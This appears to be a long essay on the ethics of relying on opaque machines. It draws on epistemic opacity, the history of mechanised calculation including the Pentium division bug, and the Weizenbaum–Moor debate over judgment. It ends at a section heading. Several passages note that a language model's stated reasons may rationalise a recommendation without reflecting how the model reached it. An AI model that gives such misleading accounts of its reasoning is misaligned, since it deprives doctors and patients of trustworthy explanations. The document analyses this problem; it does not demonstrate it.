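# The ethics of delegating reasoning to machines that do not explain themselves

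## What does it mean to hand reasoning to a machine that does not explain itself?

People delegate reasoning to a machine when they believe its conclusion, or act on it, without redoing the work. People have long done this with arithmetic, and it troubles almost nobody. Machines now also diagnose diseases, make predictions, prove theorems and give advice, often in ways no person can follow. The ethical questions are when people may rely on such results and what they owe to those affected. These questions draw on the theory of knowledge, where the same machines have raised a separate problem. Beisbart (2026) observes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that many people already base beliefs on the outputs of diagnostic software and chatbots, while even computer scientists struggle to understand why a given input led to a given output.

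### Three machines in a hospital

Imagine a hospital with three machines, and one patient, aged 78, who meets all of them.

A nurse uses a calculator to add up a published score for the risk of stroke. The score gives two points for an age of 75 or over, one for high blood pressure and one for diabetes. The patient has all three, for a total of 4. The nurse has delegated the addition and may know nothing about the chip inside the calculator, but anyone with the printed table can get the same total in half a minute. The table doesn't include the reason age counts double, but a doctor can look it up in the studies behind the score.

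A radiologist runs a patient's chest scan through a classifier, a program trained on many thousands of earlier scans labelled by whether the patient turned out to have cancer. It returns 0.83, an estimate of the probability that a small shadow on the lung is malignant. The radiologist has handed over the work of deciding which marks in the scan matter and how much each should count, and sees only the resulting number.

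The language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text, is given the patient's notes. It recommends radiotherapy over surgery and writes four paragraphs of reasons, which mention the patient's weak lungs and the bleeding risk from a blood-thinning drug. The hospital has delegated both comparing the treatments and giving reasons for the choice. Those paragraphs may or may not report what produced the recommendation, because they are themselves the output of a process that nobody in the hospital can inspect. This is true even though the model appears to explain its recommendation more fully than the other two machines do.

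All three machines perform inference, meaning they reach a conclusion from evidence or premises, whether or not a fixed rule dictates each step. Adding up the stroke score is calculation, which is inference by a fixed rule that is stated in advance and gives the same answer whoever applies it. Reading a shadow on a lung or choosing between treatments takes judgment, because no agreed rule settles the answer and the reasoner must decide what matters and how much.

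The classifier's task counts as judgment even though the classifier only does arithmetic and, once training has fixed its settings, will normally return the same 0.83 for the same scan. Nobody could have stated beforehand the rule it would end up applying, and radiologists have no agreed rule to check it against. "Judgment" here refers to the work the person gave up and does not imply that the machine has a mind.

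How much a person delegates also depends on how they use the output. A radiologist who reads the scan and writes down an opinion before looking at the machine's score of 0.83 has delegated very little, while a colleague who orders a biopsy based on that score has delegated the reading of the scan.

### Opaque to whom, and when

Opacity is the condition of a process whose relevant steps a given person does not or cannot know. The definition that most philosophers start from comes out of a debate about computer simulation, not AI. Paul Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, argued that simulations push human beings away from the centre of science, and leave them with the problem of how to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities. Humphreys distinguished a weaker and a stronger condition:

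- A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time t if and only if, at t, there is some epistemically relevant element of the process that X does not know.
- A process is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements.

Both definitions make opacity relative to a person, so nothing is opaque in itself. Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof, where one reader counts a step as part of the theorem's justification and another finds it too trivial to list. The weaker definition also makes opacity relative to a time, so opacity can end. Humphreys notes that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now only simulate, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear.

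Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, reads "impossible" in the stronger definition as practical impossibility, which depends on an agent's limited time, money and computing power, so better tools can reduce what is impossible to know. No team of radiologists could check every multiplication inside the classifier, although a schoolchild could check any single one. Boge and Paul Grünke later added a third grade, fundamental opacity, for processes whose relevant elements nobody can know.

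A hospital needs to understand a machine's output before somebody has to act on it. The academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) defines a process as opaque when the decision-maker or responsible agent cannot survey its steps in a timely manner. If an engineer needs three weeks to trace the 0.83, the explanation will come too late for a biopsy on Thursday. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people may understand a fast machine too late to stop it.

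The phrase "epistemically relevant element" is a weak spot in Humphreys's wording, and *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) challenges it with a dilemma. If we divide a computation into a few large steps, each is plainly relevant, but a scientist can know something about all of them, so the process is not opaque. If we divide it into single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. If the switching of each transistor counts as relevant, the pocket calculator is as opaque to the nurse as the classifier is to the radiologist, and the word "opaque" no longer distinguishes the two machines.

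In one revised definition, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek call a process opaque to people who cannot survey all the steps that justify its result. Beisbart finds this still too narrow and proposes that a method is opaque to the extent that humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. This graded definition seems more useful for moral questions because it allows comparisons. On this scale, the calculator is hardly opaque at all, while the classifier is very opaque even to the people who built it.

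Crooked Timber (2026) points out that opacity in Humphreys's sense is far older than computers and also applies to much of human self-knowledge, because people can track the inputs and outputs of many of their own brain processes but have no access to what happens in between. A radiologist who sees at a glance that a shadow "looks wrong" may be in that position.

### Where the opacity comes from

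The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), traced the opacity of algorithms to three sources: secrecy, people's lack of technical training, and the scale and form of learned models. These sources call for different remedies.

A machine's reasoning can be opaque because someone chooses to keep it secret. The company that sells a classifier may refuse to reveal how it works, or a hospital may know why a patient dropped down a waiting list and decline to say. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) calls this kind of case "shallow opacity", because the party in power could find the reasons if it wanted to. Disclosure removes this kind of opacity. Reasoning can also be opaque to people who lack the training to follow it. Most doctors cannot read program code, and most patients cannot read a clinical trial. Teaching helps, and so does an expert who can read on their behalf.

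Suppose, though, that the company publishes everything and the hospital hires the best engineers it can find. The engineers can then fully understand the calculator. One line of its program adds two points for an age of 75 or over, and the programmer who wrote that line can explain what it is for. The classifier is still opaque because of how it was made.

A scan reaches the classifier as a long list of brightness values, $x$. A first layer multiplies these by a table of numbers called weights, adds some constants, and sets any negative result to zero:

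$$h = \max(0,\; Wx + b).$$

The results pass to another layer of the same form, then another, until the last one squeezes a single number into the range from 0 to 1. Before training, the weights are random and the output is worthless. Training shows the network a scan whose label is known, measures the error $L$ between output and label, and shifts every weight $w$ slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller:

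$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. After a great many repetitions the outputs become accurate. The engineers chose the number of layers, the learning procedure and the training scans. As Zednik stresses, they did not choose the values of the weights, and those values determine how the network solves the problem. Nowhere among them is there a line that says "irregular border: suspicious".

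Søgaard argues in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* that size alone, without any unfamiliar mathematics, is enough to hide why an output follows from an input. The paper starts from models that everyone finds transparent and adds one suspect property at a time. A small decision tree, which is a nest of if-then questions, is easy to follow. A tree with a million nested questions is not, even though each question is still in plain words. Continuous quantities cause much less difficulty, since people cope well with a short rule about height and age. If Søgaard is right, a printed hospital protocol of a million rules would be opaque too, and this sort of opacity is not unique to neural networks.

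Søgaard distinguishes this kind of ignorance from not knowing how the training data led to these particular weights. Two networks trained on the same scans in a different order will be influenced by different scans. An expert might reduce one kind of ignorance without reducing the other.

Zednik points out that many neural networks learn high-level representations that do not map neatly onto individual weights, so a person could memorise the weights and still miss what would explain the output. Developers usually have all the weights, yet they are often the first to ask for an explanation.

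Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of trained networks, are trying to explain how these networks work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys their results. They have extracted features that people can interpret from large language models and traced some of the circuits that connect them. Many behaviours remain unexplained, however, and the finest-grained methods can require more computing power than is practical for the most advanced models. Some methods also study a more readable stand-in for the network, but findings about the stand-in may not hold for the original, because two networks can produce the same outputs through different internal processes. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) predicts that such a theory will emerge, but describes mechanistic interpretability at present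 as largely qualitative. The classifier's opacity reflects what people understand in 2026 and could lessen as they learn more.

### What a person may want when asking "why?"

The patient hears that the machine's output was 0.83 and asks why. The patient may want to know how the machine works, why it gave this output, or why anybody should believe it. An answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered.

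How the machine works is mostly an engineer's concern. The explanation includes the layers and weights described above, and it is the same for every patient. Zednik argues that people in different roles need different knowledge, and that people affected by a decision mostly need to know which facts about the world the output tracked. For them, making a system transparent means "looking out" at the environment in which it learned.

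The question "Why did the machine give this output?" concerns a single case. Søgaard notes that a doctor can explain a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a tumour-like patch on the scan, or by saying that the patient's symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer. Software can imitate the first answer by highlighting the parts of the image that most affected the output, and the second by listing the training cases that most influenced it, though Søgaard warns that these lists are generally unreliable.

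Someone who asks why anybody should believe a machine's output is asking for a justification. An explanation describes how or why a conclusion was reached, while a justification gives good grounds for believing it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) makes a similar distinction, in which a justification tells people why a decision is good and need not describe the process that led to it.

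A person can have an explanation of a machine's output without grounds for believing it, or the reverse. Zednik retells an old and probably apocryphal story about a network trained to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. All the friendly tanks in its pictures stood in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network had learned to distinguish the weather instead. That discovery explains all its outputs but removes the grounds for believing the next one. Conversely, a hospital might find that the classifier has been right about thousands of patients like this one, and might count that record as good grounds for believing its output without knowing how it reached 0.83. Philosophers who defend this position call it computational reliabilism.

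Designers of AI systems have confused explanation with justification for decades. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), early "explanation systems" mostly showed users a justification, and William Swartout's XPLAIN program of 1983 was among the first to distinguish the two. The review gives the example of a system that cites the country's best physicians as the source of its knowledge, which may persuade a doctor to adopt the system but explains nothing. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) finds a newer form of the confusion in highlighted images that researchers select because they look convincing. It argues that explanations should give people grounds to decide whether to trust a model, which an image chosen to persuade them does not do.

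*Truthful AI* (2021) distinguishes a process explanation, which describes how a system arrived at its statement, from a rationalising explanation, which supports the statement. The two are easiest to confuse with the language model, because its four paragraphs could be either. The paragraphs about weak lungs and bleeding might make an excellent case for radiotherapy and still misdescribe how the model reached its recommendation. A doctor can use the patient's notes to check the case for radiotherapy, but not to check how the model arrived at it.

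Müller holds that people who ask "why?" about a decision want reasons that would justify it, and that a causal explanation alone will not satisfy them. That seems right about the patient, though the tank story shows that causes can matter to someone who wants reasons. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) argues that people must know exactly what a system's output means before they can ask for a reason behind it, and that nobody can find this out by inspecting the system's internal computations. Someone given the output 0.83, for example, needs to know whether it means that 83 of every 100 such shadows prove malignant, and among which patients.

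Suppose the radiologist orders the biopsy, the needle punctures the lung, and the shadow turns out to be harmless. Nobody would have minded if a machine had only added up the points for stroke. Was it wrong to let one read the scan, and if so, how does reading a scan differ from adding up points? Did the classifier's good record entitle the radiologist to believe its number, and would something still have been missing if the number had been certain? If the language model had given fluent reasons for the biopsy, should they have counted for anything? It is unclear whether the radiologist trusted the classifier or merely used it, and who must answer to the patient for the injury. The patient may be owed more than a probability. If the hospital keeps relying on the classifier for ten years, will its radiologists still be able to tell when it is wrong?

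## Why did calculation come to seem fit work for machines?

For most of recorded history, people regarded calculation as a form of thinking. Schools in Babylon, Song China and medieval France taught it alongside reading and writing. The historian Lorraine Daston (2017), in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, argues that between about 1800 and 1970 people came to see it as mechanical work rather than thinking, even though humans still did much of it. The case for giving calculation to machines is older than this change and began as a moral argument about how able people should spend their time.

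### Leibniz and the astronomers

In a 1685 manuscript, translated in the online history *Gottfried Leibniz*, the philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz described a calculating machine. A pedometer had given him the idea that wheels could do arithmetic. Blaise Pascal had already built a box that added and subtracted, and Leibniz wanted one that multiplied. To multiply 365 by 124, the user set three wheels so that three, six and five teeth stuck out. Turning another wheel added 365 to the total four times. The user then shifted the mechanism one place and added 365 twice, then shifted it another place and added 365 once. Division still took a little thought, because the user had to estimate each digit of the answer, though Leibniz believed any beginner could do that at a glance.

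Leibniz expected merchants, surveyors and navigators to want his calculating machine, but his strongest words in the manuscript are about astronomers. He wrote that the drudgery of computing kept them from correcting their tables, working on hypotheses and discussing their observations. He thought it "unworthy of excellent men to lose hours like slaves" on calculations that anyone else could safely do with the machine.

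Leibniz's appeal to dignity depends on rank. If hours of adding degrade an astronomer, they presumably also degrade the assistant who takes over. His word "safely" was also optimistic. On the surviving machine, when one carry should cause another, as in adding 1 to 99, the second does not happen automatically. A small disk sticks up through the lid, and the operator has to turn it by hand. An operator who overlooks the disk gets a wrong total.

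Leibniz also had a much larger hope, for a universal symbolic language that would turn judgment into calculation. *Leibniz On Computers* quotes his plan, under which every error, except an error of fact, would be a slip in calculation. Nobody has produced such a language. In the 1970s, Joseph Weizenbaum and James Moor disputed whether machines should take over judgment anyway.

### Prony's logarithm factory

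In 1791 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony took on the job of producing mathematical tables for the new decimal system, including the logarithms of the numbers from 1 to 200,000. He estimated that the work would take more than a lifetime, even with three or four skilled helpers. According to a story that the English mathematician Charles Babbage reprinted in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), Prony then opened Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* in a bookshop, read about the division of labour in making pins, and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way.

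Babbage describes three tiers of workers. At the top, five or six of the best mathematicians in France chose the formulas that many people working at once could most easily compute, but did almost no arithmetic themselves. Below them, seven or eight people who knew mathematics well converted the formulas into starting numbers, gave these to the third tier and checked the results. The third tier had sixty to eighty people, who only added and subtracted. Their results filled seventeen large volumes.

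Addition was enough because of a technique called the method of differences, which Babbage explains with the square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. The gaps between them are 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each gap is 2 larger than the one before. Writing $f(n)$ for the $n$th square and $\Delta f(n)$ for the gap that follows it,

$$\Delta f(n+1) = \Delta f(n) + 2, \qquad f(n+1) = f(n) + \Delta f(n).$$

A worker given the numbers 1, 3 and 2 can extend a table of squares forever without multiplying or knowing that the numbers in it are squares. Logarithms have no constant difference, but a formula that has one can approximate them closely enough over a short stretch.

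Nine-tenths of Prony's bottom tier of workers knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction, yet Babbage reports that they usually made fewer mistakes than colleagues who knew more. Prony wrote, more harshly, that the sheets with the fewest errors came from people of the most limited intelligence, who led "an automatic existence, so to speak". Babbage inferred that their work "may almost be termed mechanical" and that a calculating engine could replace the whole tier. Even three linked clocks, each striking numbers and moving the next one's hand, could produce the square numbers. Babbage wanted such an engine for a less lofty reason than Leibniz did. Dividing the work lets an employer pay only for the skill each step requires, instead of paying an accomplished mathematician to add.

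The inference is sound up to a point. Prony's workers showed that a person can get a sum right without knowing what it is for, but not that getting it right takes no mental effort. The accuracy of the tables also owed something to how Prony had organised the work. Two workshops did the same calculations separately so that each could verify the other. The second tier could also check the results without redoing them all. In the method of differences, each entry builds on the last, so a slip near the top of a column usually makes the entries below it wrong. Working out the bottom entry by another route therefore tests the whole column at once.

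*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, a post on the blog digressionsimpressions, applies Humphreys's idea of opacity to this arrangement. A step could be opaque to the worker who performed it, but the process as a whole was not opaque to the master mathematician, who could in principle check every step. Babbage took this as the model for the engine, which could work without understanding because somebody else understood the process.

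### Where the tedium went

Everyone on Prony's project worked by hand, with quill pens. Daston argues that contemporaries called the work mechanical because of the people at the bottom of the pyramid. The reorganisation of calculation began before Prony. From 1767 the British *Nautical Almanac*, a book of tables for sailors, relied on people who worked at home from printed forms that broke each calculation into steps. They were called computers, a word that mostly meant people until the mid-twentieth century. For each month's tables, the *Almanac* employed a computer, an "anti-computer" and a "comparer" to check the figures.

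The first calculating machine that a manufacturer could sell in quantity dates from 1820, but few offices used it before the 1870s. Managers who brought in machines had to redesign the work around them. The motto of Georges Bolle, head of accounting at a French railway in the 1920s, was "First organize, then mechanize." At the *Nautical Almanac*, the superintendent used to tell one man to "Do the Moon Transit" and receive copy ready for the printer four or five months later. By the early 1930s, six or seven people shared that job and followed 100 to 120 sets of instructions, and preparation took up 20 to 30 per cent of the whole calculation. The new arrangement was still at least 20 per cent cheaper, largely because the office now hired low-paid young women to run the machines.

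The women who operated the machines still bore the strain that the machines were meant to remove. Bolle thought an operator could bear punching cards for at most six and a half hours a day, and only for fourteen days in a row each month. Psychologists who studied French railway operators in 1931 counted sixteen steps in each calculation, and the operator had to keep checking the machine throughout. They concluded that nobody could sustain that level of attention for long without rest. Daston finds that the machines moved the mental burden of calculation onto other people and other tasks. Clerks took over the hours of work that Leibniz had thought unworthy of astronomers, and supervisors had new problems to solve.

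Meanwhile, skill at arithmetic stopped impressing people. Stories of the young Carl Friedrich Gauss adding at great speed were once taken as early proof of mathematical genius, but by the end of the nineteenth century lightning calculators were performing in variety shows. The psychologist Alfred Binet tested two of them in the 1890s, and one lost to a department-store cashier at multiplying small numbers. On Daston's account, people who calculated came to seem mechanical, rather than the machines coming to seem intelligent.

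Daston's examples come mainly from large offices in Britain and France, and they do not show how far low pay caused the low regard for calculation or resulted from it. Employers had learned that they could buy calculation cheaply, but neither this nor its drop in status is much evidence that it is safe to delegate. Users of early machines often had to check the answers by hand. Better engineering later gave people confidence in the results, and "automatic" did not come to imply "accurate" until the 1920s.

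### The Pentium that could not divide

People might feel safe leaving arithmetic to a machine because they know the rule in advance, because someone can check the answer independently, or because they could do the sum themselves if they had to. In 1994, a fault in Intel's newest processor, the Pentium, tested all three reasons.

The Pentium divided by a fast version of long division. At each step it took the next digit of the answer from a table of 2,048 entries built into the chip. Five entries that should have held a 2 held a 0. The method can recover from a digit that is slightly off, because later digits may be negative and make up for it, but it can't recover from a 0 in place of a 2. MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Revisited* gives what seems to be the worst case:

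$$\frac{4195835}{3145727} = 1.33382044\ldots, \qquad \text{but on the Pentium } 1.33373906\ldots$$

The error is about 61 parts in a million. When Intel (1994) finally offered to replace the chips, it put the rate of such errors at one in nine billion random pairs of numbers.

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, exposed the fault while studying twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. In *Pentium FDIV flaw*, Nicely (2011) recounts that in June 1994 a count of the primes below 20 trillion did not match the published figure. Months of searching turned up an unrelated software bug. Then, on 4 October, a Pentium and an older Intel 486 produced different sums for the same series. Nicely traced the difference to a single pair of primes and found that the Pentium got 1 divided by 824,633,702,441 wrong. Nicely then tried to rule out other causes. The error also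 appeared in a different programming language, in a spreadsheet, on a colleague's new Pentium and on a display model in an office-supply shop. It disappeared when Nicely switched off the part of the chip that did the division. Intel's support desk had no answer after six days, so on 30 October Nicely emailed people who had access to other Pentiums.

*Intel's $475 million error* (2024) recounts that Intel's own testers had already found the fault in May and that the company had corrected the design without telling customers. At first Intel would replace a chip only if the owner could show a need for the accuracy. Public anger grew, IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers, and on 20 December Intel agreed to replace the chip for any owner who asked. Intel's 1994 annual report records a pre-tax charge of $475 million for replacing and writing off the processors.

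It is still hard to say how much harm the Pentium's division fault could have done. Intel estimated that a typical user would encounter it once in 27,000 years, while IBM, which sold a competing processor, suggested that it could affect customers every few days. *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 1995) shows that the error rate depends heavily on which numbers people divide. When whole numbers under 100 were each reduced by one millionth and then divided, about one division in 400 was wrong by at least one part in a million. Thomas Nicely mostly sided with Intel, reasoning that none of roughly a million users had noticed anything in over a year.

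Those million users knew the rule of division but not the procedure inside the chip, so the Pentium was opaque to them. Intel's engineers could see the procedure, but that did not prevent the error. Pratt warns that proofs checked by hand build false confidence, and that testers are unlikely to try a table entry they wrongly believe the machine can never reach. Intel's explanation of the mistake is also in doubt. The company blamed a script that had left five entries out of the table, but *Intel's $475 million error* reports that an examination of the chip under a microscope found sixteen missing entries, eleven of them harmless. Their pattern suggests a mathematical mistake about where part of the table should end.

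The rule for division, which everyone knew, was also valuable because it settled what counted as an error. Nobody at Intel could defend the Pentium's answer to 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 as a reasonable difference of opinion. Any owner could multiply that answer by 3,145,727, subtract the result from 4,195,835 and get 256 instead of 0.

Being able to do the work by hand protected almost nobody. Most of the million users could presumably have managed a long division, but they had bought a computer to avoid doing so. Nicely could not have counted primes up to 20 trillion by hand. The ability helps only indirectly, because someone who has never understood division won't think of multiplying back to check the answer.

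Checking did expose the fault, though not every check would have worked. Nicely had computed the sums in two ways on the Pentium, but the second method relied slightly on the same faulty circuit, and its result differed from the first by less than ordinary rounding error. Only a comparison with a different kind of chip revealed the fault. Nicely later found more than fifty other machine errors, and in several cases the only warning was that a second machine gave a different result. Nicely advised running any calculation that might affect someone's life in two entirely different ways.

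Few people will do that for every sum, since it doubles the work, as it did in Prony's two workshops. With calculation, they seldom need to. The Pentium made the same mistake every time, so one careful user could warn all the others, and anyone who doubted the warning could check it by typing in the same two numbers. Tim Coe, an engineer who owned no Pentium, worked out the chip's method from a list of its wrong answers, predicted the worst case above and drove to a computer shop to confirm it. Intel's own tests had found the fault months earlier, but Intel kept the result to itself, so the tests didn't help people who already owned the chip.

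## Is handing over judgment morally different from handing over calculation?

A defendant who thinks a machine has recommended too long a sentence can't check the answer the way people could check the Pentium's division, by multiplying back. People who agree on every fact of a crime still disagree about how many years it deserves. Since the 1970s, several writers have argued that this kind of judgment is fundamentally different from calculation, so handing it to a machine would be wrong even if the machine did it well. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) replied that much of the dispute is about whether machines are competent, which people can test.

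### Deciding and choosing

The contrast between judging and calculating entered the debate about computers from a 1971 essay by the political philosopher Hannah Arendt on the Pentagon Papers, a leaked official history of the Vietnam War. Arendt said that the officials who ran the war "did not judge; they calculated". Her criticism would apply even if their arithmetic had been correct, because she objected to their putting percentages on risks and returns as if politics obeyed laws like those of physics. She attributed this to an "utterly irrational confidence in the calculability of reality".

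*The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) describes how Arendt influenced Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had fled Nazi Germany at 13. In the 1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist by turning what people typed into questions. He was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. His 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, is subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation*.

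Weizenbaum separated deciding from choosing. Deciding is computation. Once someone has fixed the goal and the rule, a procedure that a programmer can write down finds the answer. Choosing comes from judgment, which draws on what a person has lived through and cares about. When logic alone produces the answer, only one outcome is possible, and Weizenbaum says that "judgment" is then not the proper word (quoted in Berry, 2024, *Judging Computation*). In these terms, a nurse who adds up a stroke score is deciding, while a patient who weighs surgery against radiotherapy has to choose.

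Weizenbaum allowed that computers might sometimes reach "correct" decisions in courtrooms or clinics, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He compared the computer to a stranger in a foreign culture, whose grounds for a decision are bound to be inappropriate there. He therefore considered the limits on what computers should do a matter of "oughts", which no technical result could settle.

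Weizenbaum had suggested in 1972 one reason why the basis of a verdict matters even if the verdict is right. If no human being is responsible for "what the machine says", he wrote, there is no theory to agree or disagree with, and nobody has any ground on which to challenge the result. If a judge says that a sentence is long because the defendant planned the robbery for a month, a lawyer can answer that the planning took an afternoon, but if a machine gives only a number, the lawyer has nothing to answer. A machine that gave reasons would partly answer this objection, so to defend the words "always and necessarily", Weizenbaum needed to show that something is wrong with every basis a machine could ever have.

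### Machines to which nothing matters

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes reckoning, the calculating skill at which computers excel, from judgment, which he defines as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" that suits the situation. On his account, a system that judges must be able to tell a correct picture of the world from a mistaken one and must care about the difference. The distinction therefore doesn't depend on how hard the task is. Smith says existing systems "don't give a damn," a remark the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*.

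The 0.83 from the hospital's classifier is about a shadow on someone's lung only because people read it that way. If a clerk loads the wrong patient's scan, the classifier will still return a number, whereas a radiologist who cares about the patient has a motive to stop and find the right scan. Engineers can add a program that compares names and dates, but Cantwell Smith objects that this would be more reckoning, and that the mix-up would matter no more to the machine than before.

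Cantwell Smith wrote in 2019 that no approach to AI had even begun to deal with judgment. Mitchell holds that this is still true, although machines have since won gold medals in mathematics competitions by reckoning. By late 2026, machines had also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Mitchell also claims that AI cannot reliably handle "everything else", meaning situations its training did not cover. This second claim is about performance, and it has weakened. AI agents now often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day, and such jobs are full of obstacles that nobody listed in advance.

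Such successes don't refute the claim that nothing matters to the machine, but the claim's immunity to them also makes its practical importance harder to show. Suppose a system without any concern for patients did everything a caring radiologist does, including noticing the wrong scan. A defender of Cantwell Smith would have to explain what the system still lacks and why a patient should want it. People also fall short of the standard. Cantwell Smith calls judgment something to which human thinking should aspire, and a magistrate hurrying through forty cases in a morning may do little more than reckon. The patient or defendant needs to know how the machine compares with the people who would otherwise decide, rather than with an ideal judge.

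### Acting for the right reasons

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) makes the objection more exact with two arguments against weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgment to a set of rules, so a machine that runs on rules can't exercise it. The second is that even if the machine always did what a good soldier would do, it would not do so for the right reasons.

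Two hypothetical cases support the second objection. In the first, a soldier enlists to kill members of an ethnic group he hates, but shoots only at legitimate targets. In the second, a sociopath obeys the laws of war without being moved by moral reasons. An army would be wrong to deliberately recruit either soldier, even if neither ever broke a rule. An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath because, on this view, it cannot treat anything as a reason.

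The objection about rules applies to machines whose programmers must write down the moral principles. It is weaker now because a trained network doesn't need anyone to state its rule. Moor had already given a similar reply to Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who thought that all intelligent behaviour draws on abilities nobody could program. Moor pointed out that what looks lawless in a person's conscious experience may follow laws at a level the person isn't aware of.

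The objection about reasons is harder to dismiss, partly because it is modest. Purves and colleagues say that other considerations can outweigh it, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. They also accept the awkward consequence that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would face a moral objection that an ordinary landmine does not, because only the selective mine chooses whom to kill. They would still count the selective mine as an improvement in sparing civilians. But it is hard to see who could make the extra objection on their own behalf. A farmer who crosses the field unharmed has no complaint, and a soldier killed by the selective mine seems no worse treated than one killed by an ordinary mine.

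Philosophers disagree about whether machines could ever act for moral reasons. Purves and colleagues tie moral judgment to conscious experience. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that it does not require such experience. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport because of it, without any accompanying feeling. If desires and intentions also consist in what they lead an agent to do, then an entity with no inner experience could have them and could act on a moral reason. Semler does not say that existing systems have the required abilities. On this argument, though, whether an unconscious machine can act for moral reasons depends on what that particular machine can do.

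The right-reasons argument also applies to fewer cases than it first seems to. A radiologist who orders a biopsy because of the 0.83 can do it for the patient's sake, and the machine's lack of motives matters no more than an X-ray film's. The argument applies when the machine's conclusion is acted on with no person involved, or with a person who only presses the button.

### Moor on competence

Moor starts from the question of whether computers make decisions at all. In a narrow sense, making a decision is just arriving at a course of action, as someone does when picking a card for a conjuror. In a broad sense it includes investigating the options and weighing them. Moor argues that computers can decide in the broad sense, and the example is a program for playing checkers (draughts) that the computer scientist Arthur Samuel wrote. Exploring every line of play would have taken about $10^{21}$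 centuries. Samuel's program looked a few moves ahead instead and scored each position it might reach with a formula that had roughly the form

$$V = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_n p_n.$$

Each $p$ measures a feature of the board, and each $w$ is the weight given to that feature. The program played many games, some against itself, adjusting the weights and trying new features from a stockpile until it beat a human champion. So Moor's main example was already a machine that partly learned its own rule.

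Moor argues that people can give a computer the power to make decisions, which he distinguishes from the ability to make them. Many people may have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power. Moor thinks those who say that humans make the decisions and merely use computers to do so confuse the two. Voters use the president to decide things, and the president still decides them. He thinks it is important to call what the computer does decision making because "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control".

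How well a computer makes decisions is then an empirical question, and the answer can differ from task to task. Moor faulted both the enthusiasts and the sceptics of the time for claiming to know the answer already. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, had predicted that computers would "in the visible future" handle the whole range of problems that human minds do. Dreyfus had concluded in 1972 that further significant progress was extremely unlikely. Much of the evidence Moor wanted is now available, and it contradicts Dreyfus's conclusion. Moor conceded that computers were bad at puns, but a language model in 2026 can explain the one he gave as an example, that Christopher Columbus "had global recognition which no computer has ever had".

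Different kinds of decisions call for different evidence of competence. Under what Moor calls *clear standards*, everyone can classify each decision, or each series of decisions, as correct or incorrect. A long record, preferably from varied situations, is then enough to judge competence. For example, a bettor who regularly picks winning horses needs no justification, and for one who regularly loses, justifications are "small consolation". Under *fuzzy standards*, at least some decisions are hard to classify, and justifications matter more the fuzzier the standards are. Nobody can count how many of a professor's grades are correct, but a colleague can ask why an essay got a B and see whether the answer makes sense.

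Moor's example of a machine working under fuzzy standards was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on which antibiotics to give. It had more than 200 rules, each linking conditions to a conclusion, and it could display the rules that led to its advice. A doctor could therefore check its competence without knowing its record. In an early evaluation, experts accepted 75 per cent of its recommendations. That figure measures agreement with the experts, who disagreed among themselves about some treatments.

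Moor uses this distinction to question what Weizenbaum means by a "basis". It could be the machine's internal workings or the justifications it can offer, and Weizenbaum had not shown that either must always be unacceptable. The comparison with a foreigner confuses lack of information with lack of competence, since a visiting doctor may treat a community's illnesses better than anyone who lives there. Similarly, a computer cannot catch a bacterial infection but may be very good at deciding what to do about one. Moor thought it at least conceivable that a computer would defend its verdicts with detailed precedents or a "superb philosophical theory of justice". Language models now produce both on request, though the quality varies.

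Moor's method faces a problem with language models that it did not face with MYCIN, which displayed the rules it had used. A professor might grade essays by their handwriting and then write sensible comments to match. A colleague who read the comments would approve each grade but learn nothing about how the professor will treat the next untidy essay. If a language model's reasons are like those comments, they can support its verdict in one case without being evidence that it is generally competent.

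Moor also doesn't say who should evaluate the justifications. Judges who think prison should deter crime will rate the same reasons differently from judges who think it should give people what they deserve. So before anyone can test a sentencing tool by its justifications, someone has to decide what a good justification is, and testing can't settle that.

Moor's empirical attitude is also a reason not to trust computers too readily. "The computer says so" should carry no weight unless someone has rigorously tested the computer at that task. Moor imagines a company announcing that a computer has decided on a 20 per cent layoff, when the computer only listed the 20 per cent of staff who had worked there for the shortest time.

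### Three maxims that fail, and one limit

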